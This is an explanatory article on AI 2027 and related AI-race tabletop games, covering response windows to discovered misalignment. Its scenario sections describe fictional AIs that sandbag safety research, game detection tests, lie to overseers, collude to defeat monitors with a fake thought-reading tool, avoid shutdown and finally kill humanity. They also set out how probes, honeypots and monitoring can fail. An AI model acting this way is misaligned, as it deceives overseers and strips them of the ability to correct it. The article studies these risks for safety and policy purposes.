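# Scenarios that leave only months to respond to discovered AI misalignment

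## What these exercises are, and why gradual progress can still leave only months

Since 2018, AI policy researchers have used written scenarios and role-playing games to explore how the arrival of very advanced AI might go. In some of these exercises, AI progress has been fast but gradual when evidence appears that the leading system is working against the company that built it. With a rival close behind, the company and its government have weeks or months to decide whether to slow down or continue. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published online in April 2025. Its story splits into two endings when a committee votes on the suspect system. Humanity dies out in the race ending, and people stay in control in the slowdown ending.

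In this literature, *misalignment* means that an AI system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. A system that flatters its users and covers up failed experiments because training rewarded impressive results is misaligned even if it has no plan. In *adversarial misalignment*, the system knows of the difference and deceives its developers or works against them. *AI 2027* includes both kinds, with a model called Agent-3 that mostly tries to look good and a successor, Agent-4, that schemes against its developers.

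The *response window* is the time between the first usable evidence of misalignment and the point when people can no longer correct the system. Its length depends on the speed of *takeoff*, the transition from AI that matches the best people at research to AI far beyond them. Takeoff ends in *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A *continuous takeoff* happens in many steps rather than one sudden jump, though the steps may follow each other quickly.

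Competition limits how much of the window a developer can use. A *lead* is how many months the front-running company or country is ahead of its nearest rival. In *AI 2027*, the fictional front-runner OpenBrain leads other companies by three to nine months in 2025, but leads the Chinese company DeepCent by only two months by August 2027. *Spending the lead* means using those months to slow down for safety work while staying in front.

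### Forecasts, scenarios and games

A forecast attaches a date or a probability to a stated event, so anyone can score it later. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion paper to *AI 2027*, assumes that an AI able to do the coding work of the best human engineers arrives in March 2027. On that assumption, it forecasts that the first AI able to do the whole job of the best human AI researcher will arrive in July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028.

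A written scenario takes one path through that uncertainty and follows it month by month. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a way for decision-makers to prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". It traces the method to Herman Kahn's work at the research organisation RAND in the 1960s, and to Royal Dutch Shell, whose scenario planning helped it come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, so a reader can find every step of *AI 2027* reasonable and still give its exact sequence almost no chance. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a full scenario anyway because, they say, doing so made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

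In a tabletop game, players take the roles of companies, governments and sometimes AIs, and decide turn by turn what to do. The writer of a scenario chooses how the president reacts, whereas in a game a player has to react on the spot, with poor information and opposition from other players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on games at RAND, recommends the method for policy problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. The games don't yield probabilities, because the organisers choose both the crisis and the players.

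Scenarios and games are also poor checks on each other when the same people make both. About 25 tabletop exercises fed into the writing of *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group's own game then opens inside the scenario, in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The game takes four hours and eight to 14 players, and the group has run it more than 30 times. Its designers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in the story that feels to them close to a robust prediction. The game assumes this starting position, so the players' choices cannot confirm it.

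### From Intelligence Rising to AI 2040

The oldest of these exercises is Intelligence Rising, a game about states and technology companies racing to build transformative AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role play and got its rules at a design workshop in Oxford in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of the next five years of AI. He complained that most such stories are written backwards from a chosen ending, so he wrote the year 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and carried on. He warned that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly everything right, though this is a friendly verdict, since the blog's writer, Scott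 Alexander, had helped him write *AI 2027*. Among the misses it lists are two events that came earlier than he predicted: American limits on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy, which came in 2022 rather than 2025.

*AI 2027* used the same forward method, with three co-authors, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander rewriting the prose. The group finished the race ending first, then returned to the same branching point and wrote a more hopeful one.

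RAND's "Day After AGI" games are named for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ten to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers in a two-hour game with two turns. In the version that Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, the players first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learn a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of such simulations.

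The newest of these exercises is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor summarised the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research while the industry builds safeguards.

### The progress multiplier

Time runs short in *AI 2027* because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems. *AI 2027* measures the resulting speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". The multiplier covers algorithmic progress, which means better methods for turning a given amount of computing power into capable AI. If a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with its current AI as it would in N weeks without help from any AI built after 2024, its multiplier is N.

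The multiplier counts everything that takes time in research, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it is far lower than the speed of the AIs themselves. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, but the multiplier is only 4. The AIs write code almost instantly, though experiments still need chips, and people still have better judgment about which ones to run.

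The multiplier lets one calculate how much algorithmic progress happens during an investigation. Suppose a safety team needs three weeks to find out whether a suspicious test result means anything. If the multiplier is M, there is as much algorithmic progress in those three weeks as people working without AI help would make in 3 × M weeks.

That figure needs a correction because algorithms account for only part of AI progress. About half of the progress before automation came from using more computing power, and the supply of chips does not speed up when AI systems write the code. *AI 2027* therefore estimates that a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. The last column below makes the same adjustment to each row by averaging the multiplier with 1, which represents the unchanged pace of progress from compute.

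| Multiplier | When *AI 2027* reaches it | Ordinary algorithmic progress in three weeks | Ordinary progress overall in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | around the end of 2026 | 6 weeks | about 4.5 weeks |
| 10x | June 2027 | 30 weeks, about 7 months | about 4 months |
| 50x | September 2027 | 150 weeks, nearly 3 years | about 18 months |

A developer that halts research during the inquiry gives up the progress these numbers measure, and a rival that keeps going gains ground. If the developer carries on, its systems will have advanced by that amount when the investigators finish. At 2x, the findings still describe roughly the system the company is using, but at 50x they may describe one that is several generations out of date. Investigators can use AI help as well, but the most capable AI available is the system under suspicion.

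The second caveat is diminishing returns. The multiplier compares only speeds, so a high one doesn't mean there are more discoveries to make. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. At 100x it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off, which would take 18 to 37 days instead of five to ten years. The "nearly three years" in the table is therefore an upper figure, which holds only if three more years of findings remain. Levelling off would help a slow-moving safety team only if it came while people could still understand and correct the system, and a plateau well above human ability would come too late.

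### Many steps in few months

Gradual progress gives some warning, because weaker and less dangerous systems come before the dangerous ones and people can study them. But continuity only limits the size of each step, not how quickly the steps follow one another. The multiplier in *AI 2027* goes from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Each value is at most two and a half times the one before, yet the last four fall within half a year.

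In the companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would take to get from each milestone to the next. To get calendar time, they shortened these estimates using a multiplier that rises smoothly between milestones. All the dates assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027*, race ending | Median forecast | Multiplier | People alone would need, to reach the next milestone |
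|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all the thinking work in AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
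| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The first gap requires four years of human work, which would take almost ten months at a constant 5x and about two months at a constant 25x. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, where the multiplier climbs from 5x to 25x, the median is 0.3 years, or about four months. The later gaps require far more work, 19 and 95 years, but the multiplier has grown by then too. The central estimates add up to about 118 years of unaided research, which the scenario fits into nine months and the median forecast into thirteen, without any sudden jump in the model.

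These inputs are uncertain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They estimate that people working without AI would need between 2.4 years and a million years to close the last gap.

In the story, usable evidence against Agent-4 turns up in September 2027. In the race ending, the AI Futures Project marks December as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future, which leaves about three months to respond. Even if the multiplier had stayed at 50, those three months would have contained more than twelve years of ordinary algorithmic progress, before accounting for diminishing returns.

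The window to respond could also open earlier than it does in *AI 2027*, where Agent-3 and Agent-4 reason in a form that people cannot read. Current models mostly write out their reasoning as text, called a *chain of thought*, which people or other models can inspect. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

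They are also unsure of the pace. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks within 2027, but they call it plausible that this happens up to about five times slower or faster. If the three-month window scales with the length of that transition, it becomes fifteen months at the slow end. At the fast end it becomes less than three weeks, which would be too short for the safety team to finish its inquiry.

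The writers have since added a note that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication and that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding a further three to five years later. A later start gives governments and companies more time to prepare, but it does not by itself lengthen the response window, which depends on how fast AI improves once it is doing most of the research.

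## AI 2027: how the misalignment is found, and what follows from racing or slowing down

In *AI 2027*, the response window opens in September 2027, when OpenBrain gets Agent-4 running. A single copy of Agent-4 running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does about a year of work every week. The company has about ten researchers with at least a year of experience aligning systems of this kind. They spend September trying to find out whether Agent-4 is deceiving them, and come to strongly suspect that it is.

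### September: the evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain has a written Spec that sets out the goals and rules its models should follow. Nobody can write those goals directly into a neural network, so the company trains the model and then watches how it behaves. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part concerns honesty, but outside a narrow area where graders can check the answers, a claim that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. This training gives Agent-4 drives to solve tasks, advance AI research and gain influence. The AI Futures Project compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

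The copies of Agent-4, working as a collective, know that their goals differ from OpenBrain's. They don't try to escape, because Agent-4 will get to design its successor, Agent-5, if OpenBrain trusts it. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. Until then it *sandbags* (deliberately underperforms) on the small share of safety research that might succeed or expose it. It does most of its other work as instructed, partly because OpenBrain would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful.

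Agent-3, which is responsible for testing Agent-4, finds a clue when it adds noise, a random disturbance, to some of Agent-4's copies. Noise should make a system worse or leave it about the same. Instead, the disturbed copies do better on some safety tasks but not on most other tasks, which suggests that the undisturbed copies were putting effort into doing badly on those safety tasks. Agent-4 had expected a test of this kind and had deliberately underperformed on some unrelated tasks to spoil the comparison, but it picked the wrong ones.

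More alarms come from *probes*, detectors that read a model's internal activity. OpenBrain trained them on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people or hiding backdoors in code. The probes fire often on Agent-4, which seems to think about deception and AI takeover even during unrelated work. But probes give false alarms, and Agent-4 has good reason to think about these subjects whenever it does safety research, so OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm is false.

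Honeypots, which are staged temptations to misbehave, catch no misbehaviour. They are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so it recognises them and behaves well. The safety team learns more from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. These experiments give fairly clear evidence that if a model were scheming, OpenBrain's training would not remove the scheming and its tests would not reliably detect it. Agent-4's good test record is therefore weak evidence that it is aligned, although the experiments can't show that Agent-4 itself is scheming.

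The most worried researchers argue that their methods could not rule out scheming, that several tests hint at it, and that the probes keep firing in everyday use. Colleagues reply that such tests are prone to false positives, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while copies of Agent-3 monitor it inside secure datacentres. The second claim is weak because Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. The AI Futures Project also estimates that if OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for a monitor that takes a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

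The researchers circulate an internal memo setting out their concerns about Agent-4. In August, OpenBrain and government officials had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres where anything suspicious turned up, but nobody in the September meetings proposes using it. The safety team asks for a milder response, which is to shelve Agent-4 until they can finish more tests and bring back Agent-3 to design a new system that is transparent and trustworthy, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

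AI 2027 calls it very plausible that in reality nobody would catch scheming like Agent-4's, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work and it's unclear how hard the leading company will look.

### October: the leak and the committee

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public first learns of Agent-4 from the article, which also describes its extreme scores on tests of persuasion and biological weapons knowledge. Congress issues subpoenas. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. America's allies also resent that OpenBrain and the government had only let them see obsolete models.

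The White House was already nervous because the speed of AI progress kept surprising it. It now fears Agent-4 and also OpenBrain, whose aims may differ from the country's. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.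 Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

Both sides agree that DeepCent is close, but they disagree about how to act on incomplete evidence when one kind of mistake could give control of the world to an AI and the other could give it to China. The chief executive feigns neutrality and offers a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. But experiments with model organisms had just shown that a scheming model could keep its goals through OpenBrain's safety training.

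The committee then votes, and the story splits into two endings. The vote is 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other.

### The race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safety measures. In practice, it changes the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, which are roughly the measures in the chief executive's compromise. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 has the same goals. It has become more careful and no longer sets off the tests that had exposed it, so OpenBrain is worse informed than before.

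Agent-4 now works on Agent-5 and faces the problem its makers failed to solve, which is how to give a new system the intended goals. It has far greater resources than they did, with 300,000 superhuman researchers running at 60 times human speed. OpenBrain's ten or so safety researchers have many copies of Agent-3 to help them, but can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Agent-4 finds its own goals too complicated to copy, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats.

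Agent-4 does most of its work on aligning Agent-5 to itself openly, because it looks very much like research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. Weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask about these lies, Agent-4 pretends the research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The safety team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores these as well.

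By November Agent-4 understands its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as very long but readable code. This produces Agent-5, and OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies. The company still uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 as monitors, but Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-2, the weakest of the three, does most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and nobody can justify paying more for a less capable model. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results on every test case but reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The Oversight Committee, which already believes that things are probably fine, gives Agent-5 more independence.

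In November, China asks for a pause. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and the General Secretary fears that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government. China's own safety researchers have also alarmed him by arguing that the systems are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while the country is winning, and he agrees. A two-month lead was considered too small to allow a slowdown in October, and a three-month lead is now considered too valuable to give up, but no one in this ending says how large a lead would justify slowing down.

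In December, the members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals who have access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours a day. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence through ordinary politics. After December, people most likely can no longer switch it off.

By mid-2028 in the story, Agent-5 controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the company releases it to the public. The economy grows rapidly, and people who lose their jobs receive generous support. The AI safety community is mocked because the disasters it predicted haven't happened. Only China's system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries then set up special economic zones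 where AIs direct the construction of factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries sign a peace agreement to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to care about everyone but inherits the goals of both misaligned systems. It waits a long time before acting because it cares far more about succeeding than about speed, and people trust it more the longer it does no harm. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans are in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It keeps scans of the victims' brains and colonises the solar system.

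### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, public pressure and their own fears lead the committee members to vote to slow down. OpenBrain doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately, because the faction that wants to go faster is still strong. It first locks the shared memory that the copies use to exchange thoughts. The half a million copies then have to message each other in English, on the same office chat system that human employees use.

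This makes it much harder for Agent-4 to keep its lies consistent. Many copies have to invent new lies to cover old ones, and weaker models can read the whole chat fast enough to help the safety team find the lies, which then become training data for a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier lie detectors because they gave so many false alarms.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its safety expertise fivefold. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all give the same simple story, that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict each other when the interpretability experts press for details.

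Agent-4 turns out to have mostly solved *mechanistic interpretability*, the problem of understanding a neural network from its inner workings, and to have hidden the solution so it could align the next system to itself. The company's leaders now have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The AI Futures Project remarks that far less evidence would have convinced most people.

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in written English. The company avoids training the reasoning to look good, since that would teach the system to hide things. According to AI 2027, stronger methods will probably be necessary by then, so the team also uses *paraphrasers*, which reword the reasoning to make secret codes difficult, and has separate copies make, explain and carry out large plans. Safer-1 is much weaker than Agent-4, speeding up algorithmic progress barely 20-fold where Agent-4 could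 manage 70-fold. It is also still misaligned, because its training resembles Agent-4's. But people can generally follow its reasoning, so they would quickly notice any serious plot, and they can see how its goals went wrong.

According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans have little chance of keeping up with research at this speed and the team thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries in order to shape its successor, and it is now helping to build one. It isn't clear when this help takes place, since in the main text Agent-4 is shut down and older models such as Agent-3 carry on before Safer-1 appears. OpenBrain has some protection because it builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's early training and removes the memory format that people couldn't read. But the hopeful ending still depends on Agent-4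 failing to slip anything past its supervisors, and perhaps on it accepting shutdown without resisting, which some critics doubt.

Slowing down also weakens OpenBrain's position. It spends October training a model weaker than the one it had in September, while DeepCent rushes ahead. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The heads of the other companies accept token payments for their chips and don't sue, because they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does and they get seats in the merged project.

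The merged project gives a few people great power, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. They could, for example, train the AIs to be secretly loyal to a small group. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and partly because the new design lets people read the AIs' reasoning, which makes secret loyalties hard to hide. The committee requires its full approval for any change to the Spec and lets every member read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models.

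By December OpenBrain has lost its lead, and DeepCent's systems are about as capable as its own. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, and China fears that this will soon put America out of reach. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. They reach no agreement because neither government trusts the verification technology or wants to be seen giving in.

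In January 2028 the enlarged team produces Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning the researchers can read. The researchers try many training methods, read each resulting model's reasoning to see how its goals went wrong, and change the method. The AIs do most of the intellectual work, which would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. Possible ingredients include making it harder for a model to tell that it is in training, and using about 40% of the computing budget for alignment training instead of 1%.

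Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, so OpenBrain has taken roughly three months to regain that level. That is longer than its initial two-month lead, which is consistent with DeepCent catching up in December. Without the pooled chips and the American cyberattacks that slow DeepCent by about 25%, OpenBrain would probably have fallen behind.

China faces the same problem in January and handles it worse. It suspects that its own system is misaligned like Agent-4, but it can't slow down without losing ground, and it has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August. DeepCent adopts a quick fix that everyone present believes in, but it fails.

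From this point the slowdown ending becomes a race again. In February 2028 Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200, against 150 for China's system. The president can do nothing, race, or seek a compromise with China, and he chooses to race. Humans can no longer read Safer-3's thoughts and rely on Safer-2 to read them. In April Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. The AIs themselves write most of its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe, and some of the safety team beg for more time. The people asking for caution won a similar argument in October, but this time OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Things turn out well because Safer-4 is aligned, which nobody had been able to confirm.

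In July 2028 China's DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems negotiate a treaty for the public and a real one for themselves, which a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing. The vice president wins the 2028 election, and the following years bring cures for many diseases and an income for everyone. Around 2030, China's AI systems help protesters overthrow its government without bloodshed, and the world's countries join a federation that the United States clearly controls.

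### Where the endings differ

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What OpenBrain does about Agent-4 | makes quick fixes that silence the warning signs | cuts its copies off from one another, questions them and shuts it down |
| Its successor | Agent-5 (November 2027), which Agent-4 builds to serve itself | Safer-1 (October, 20x, misaligned but readable), then Safer-2 (January 2028, aligned) |
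| Monitors | older models, in a system largely of Agent-5's own design | people and weaker models that read its reasoning, until Safer-3 |
| OpenBrain's computing power | no pooling | rises from 20% to 50% of the world's total |
| DeepCent | three months behind in November 2027 | level in December 2027, behind again by February 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| US–China treaty | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned AI and a misaligned one |
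| Around 2030 | almost all humans die | humans survive, and a small American group may hold lasting power |

In both endings, the committee has the same evidence and faces the same public pressure. AI 2027 gives pressure and fear as the reasons for the vote to slow down, but in the race ending they are not quite enough. A reader can therefore learn little from the vote about how strong the evidence against Agent-4 is. The leak matters because, before it, the decision lay with company leaders who were already leaning towards carrying on.

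In AI 2027, OpenBrain finds proof that Agent-4 is scheming only in the slowdown ending, after the committee votes to slow down. It gets the proof by locking the shared memory, bringing in outsiders and questioning copies in isolation, none of which it does while it still trusts the system. In the race ending, Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and it ensures that none appears. In this scenario, a committee that required proof before slowing down would therefore never get it.

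Safer-1 is no better behaved than Agent-4, and OpenBrain gives up more than two-thirds of its research speedup to build it. But the researchers can read Safer-1's reasoning, so they can repeatedly check whether changes in training have worked, which they couldn't do with Agent-4. They can read the reasoning of only two generations of models, though, over about four months from October to February.

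Pooling the computing power makes up for the time lost to the other measures. OpenBrain can study Safer-1, for example, but using it lets DeepCent catch up. The government pools the computing power within weeks, with the help of companies that have strong commercial reasons to resist. It had prepared the plan in August to protect the lead over China, before anyone thought of using it to make time for a safety investigation.

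Slowing down delays superintelligence by only about four months. It also changes surprisingly little of what ordinary people would see before 2030, so people in the race ending would think they were in the slowdown ending. In both endings, the economy booms, the public comes to like AI, and the superpowers sign a treaty that their AIs designed. The two endings also use almost the same wording to describe how gently AIs in government handle job losses.

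The slowdown ending also leaves open who should control the aligned AI. The Oversight Committee effectively commands it, but AI 2027 argues that this can't last, and that power must eventually either pass to elected bodies or be openly seized. It presents both as plausible. Congress might win control if some committee members alerted it, but the committee could also use superintelligent advice to hold on to power indefinitely, perhaps behind a democratic façade.

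### How the writers describe the two endings

AI 2027 reaches its two endings by different methods. For the race ending, the writers followed what seemed most plausible to them at each step, so it is closer to a forecast. For the slowdown ending, they chose the result in advance and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control after the October vote. Their answer went through several versions.

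In *daniel kokotaljo*, an interview with *AI 2027*'s lead writer, Sun asked how a scenario forecast differs from speculative fiction. Kokotajlo answered that most fiction aims to entertain or make a point, while *AI 2027* was an attempt to guess what would happen. His answer fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending, which was written to reach a hopeful result.

The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend either ending. It endorses slowing down over racing, but rejects many of the other decisions in both branches. It says the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and shows people muddling through thanks to luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. The project published this ending partly to draw criticism from people more optimistic than itself. It suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming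 for something like this path. Judging by its conversations with employees at such companies, most of them don't expect to need a slowdown because they expect the AIs to be aligned from the start.

Others find the slowdown ending even less believable. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen used to do safety research, praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path. It says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The plot gives that criticism some support, since the ending needs Agent-4 to leave Safer-1 unharmed, an alignment method that works within about three months, rival companies that give up their chips, and a superintelligence that turns out to be aligned although nobody could check. Larsen and his co-authors concede that the ending is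 optimistic about alignment. They say they wanted the best available account of success from that starting point, and anyone who rejects it still has to describe a better one.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI 2027 team, proposes a long delay as a better alternative. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, the government shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and gives their computing power to one project under a small committee.

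## How tabletop games of the AI race have turned out

The writers of *AI 2027* decided how the Oversight Committee voted, but in a tabletop game the players decide.

### How a game runs

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played in one of the AI Futures Project's games and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. A dozen people sat around a conference table, and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team guided them. Adler played the AI, and three others played the US president, his chief of staff and the entire AI safety community.

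Each player takes on a character with some influence over AI and pursues that character's goals, drawing on experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. AI abilities grow at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts, so the AI character becomes more capable with every round, including at training its successors.

The three months that people have to respond in the race ending of *AI 2027* would fill about one round of the game, giving players half an hour to notice that something is wrong, argue about it and act. Players can't spend a month testing the AI, as OpenBrain's safety team does, so the facilitator or the AI player has to decide what the tests would show. The games therefore show more about how people decide under pressure than about whether they would find evidence of misalignment.

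Before the first round, Adler rolled dice to determine his AI character's values. The roll reflects his and the *AI 2027* team's view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful AI may or may not share human values. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity if it couldn't have both. In another of the project's games, the AI player drew from a range of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The other players may not know the result, so they have to judge the AI by what it does, as a developer would.

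In Intelligence Rising, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Nobody plays the AI. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results using each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often a roll of the dice.

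Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree. The designers define it as AI that would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to learn whether it is safe. Earlier AI products cause problems such as misinformation, which lower a shared global stability score unless someone deals with them. Each team has its own way to win, but it is also possible for everyone to lose.

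The two games also use different timescales. In *Intelligence Rising*, a round covers two years and a game often spans ten to fourteen years, according to the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

| | AI Futures Project's game | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 to 14 | usually 8 to 12 |
| Length | about four hours | about four hours |
| Time covered by one round | a few months | two years |
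| Starting point | about nine months before superintelligence | several rounds before transformative AI |
| Who plays the AI | one of the players | nobody |
| What decides whether the AI is safe | a draw at the start, which the AI player then acts out | a dice roll when a team deploys it |

Intelligence Rising is played in two-year rounds, so a three-month window is too short to show up. Instead, a team decides once, near the end, whether to deploy its system or wait.

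### The AI Futures Project's games

Outsiders know how the AI Futures Project's exercises have turned out mainly from remarks by organisers and players, who are more likely to retell a surprising game than a typical one.

In one exercise, every AI was misaligned, yet the AIs more or less refused to start the rapid cycle in which AIs build ever smarter AIs, because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. Agent-4 faces the same problem in the race ending of *AI 2027* and solves it in about a month. If real systems shared the worry of the AIs in that exercise, they would hold back, and the response window could last longer than in the scenario.

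In another game, publicly known only second-hand, the Western countries' AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western governments tried to draw out its full abilities, it said it was sandbagging, which horrified them because they thought it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI. Signs of sandbagging are part of the evidence against Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, but in this game an aligned AI sandbagged and openly said so.

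The most informative public account is by one player, who took part in two variants of the game and compared them. The player wrote under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what happened but not who was there.

The first variant resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's later proposal for a long delay. By design, the American executive was far more worried about AI and far more competent than the participants expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

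In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered human extinction and American dominance through AI equally unacceptable. The people playing the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act. This time the AIs won easily.

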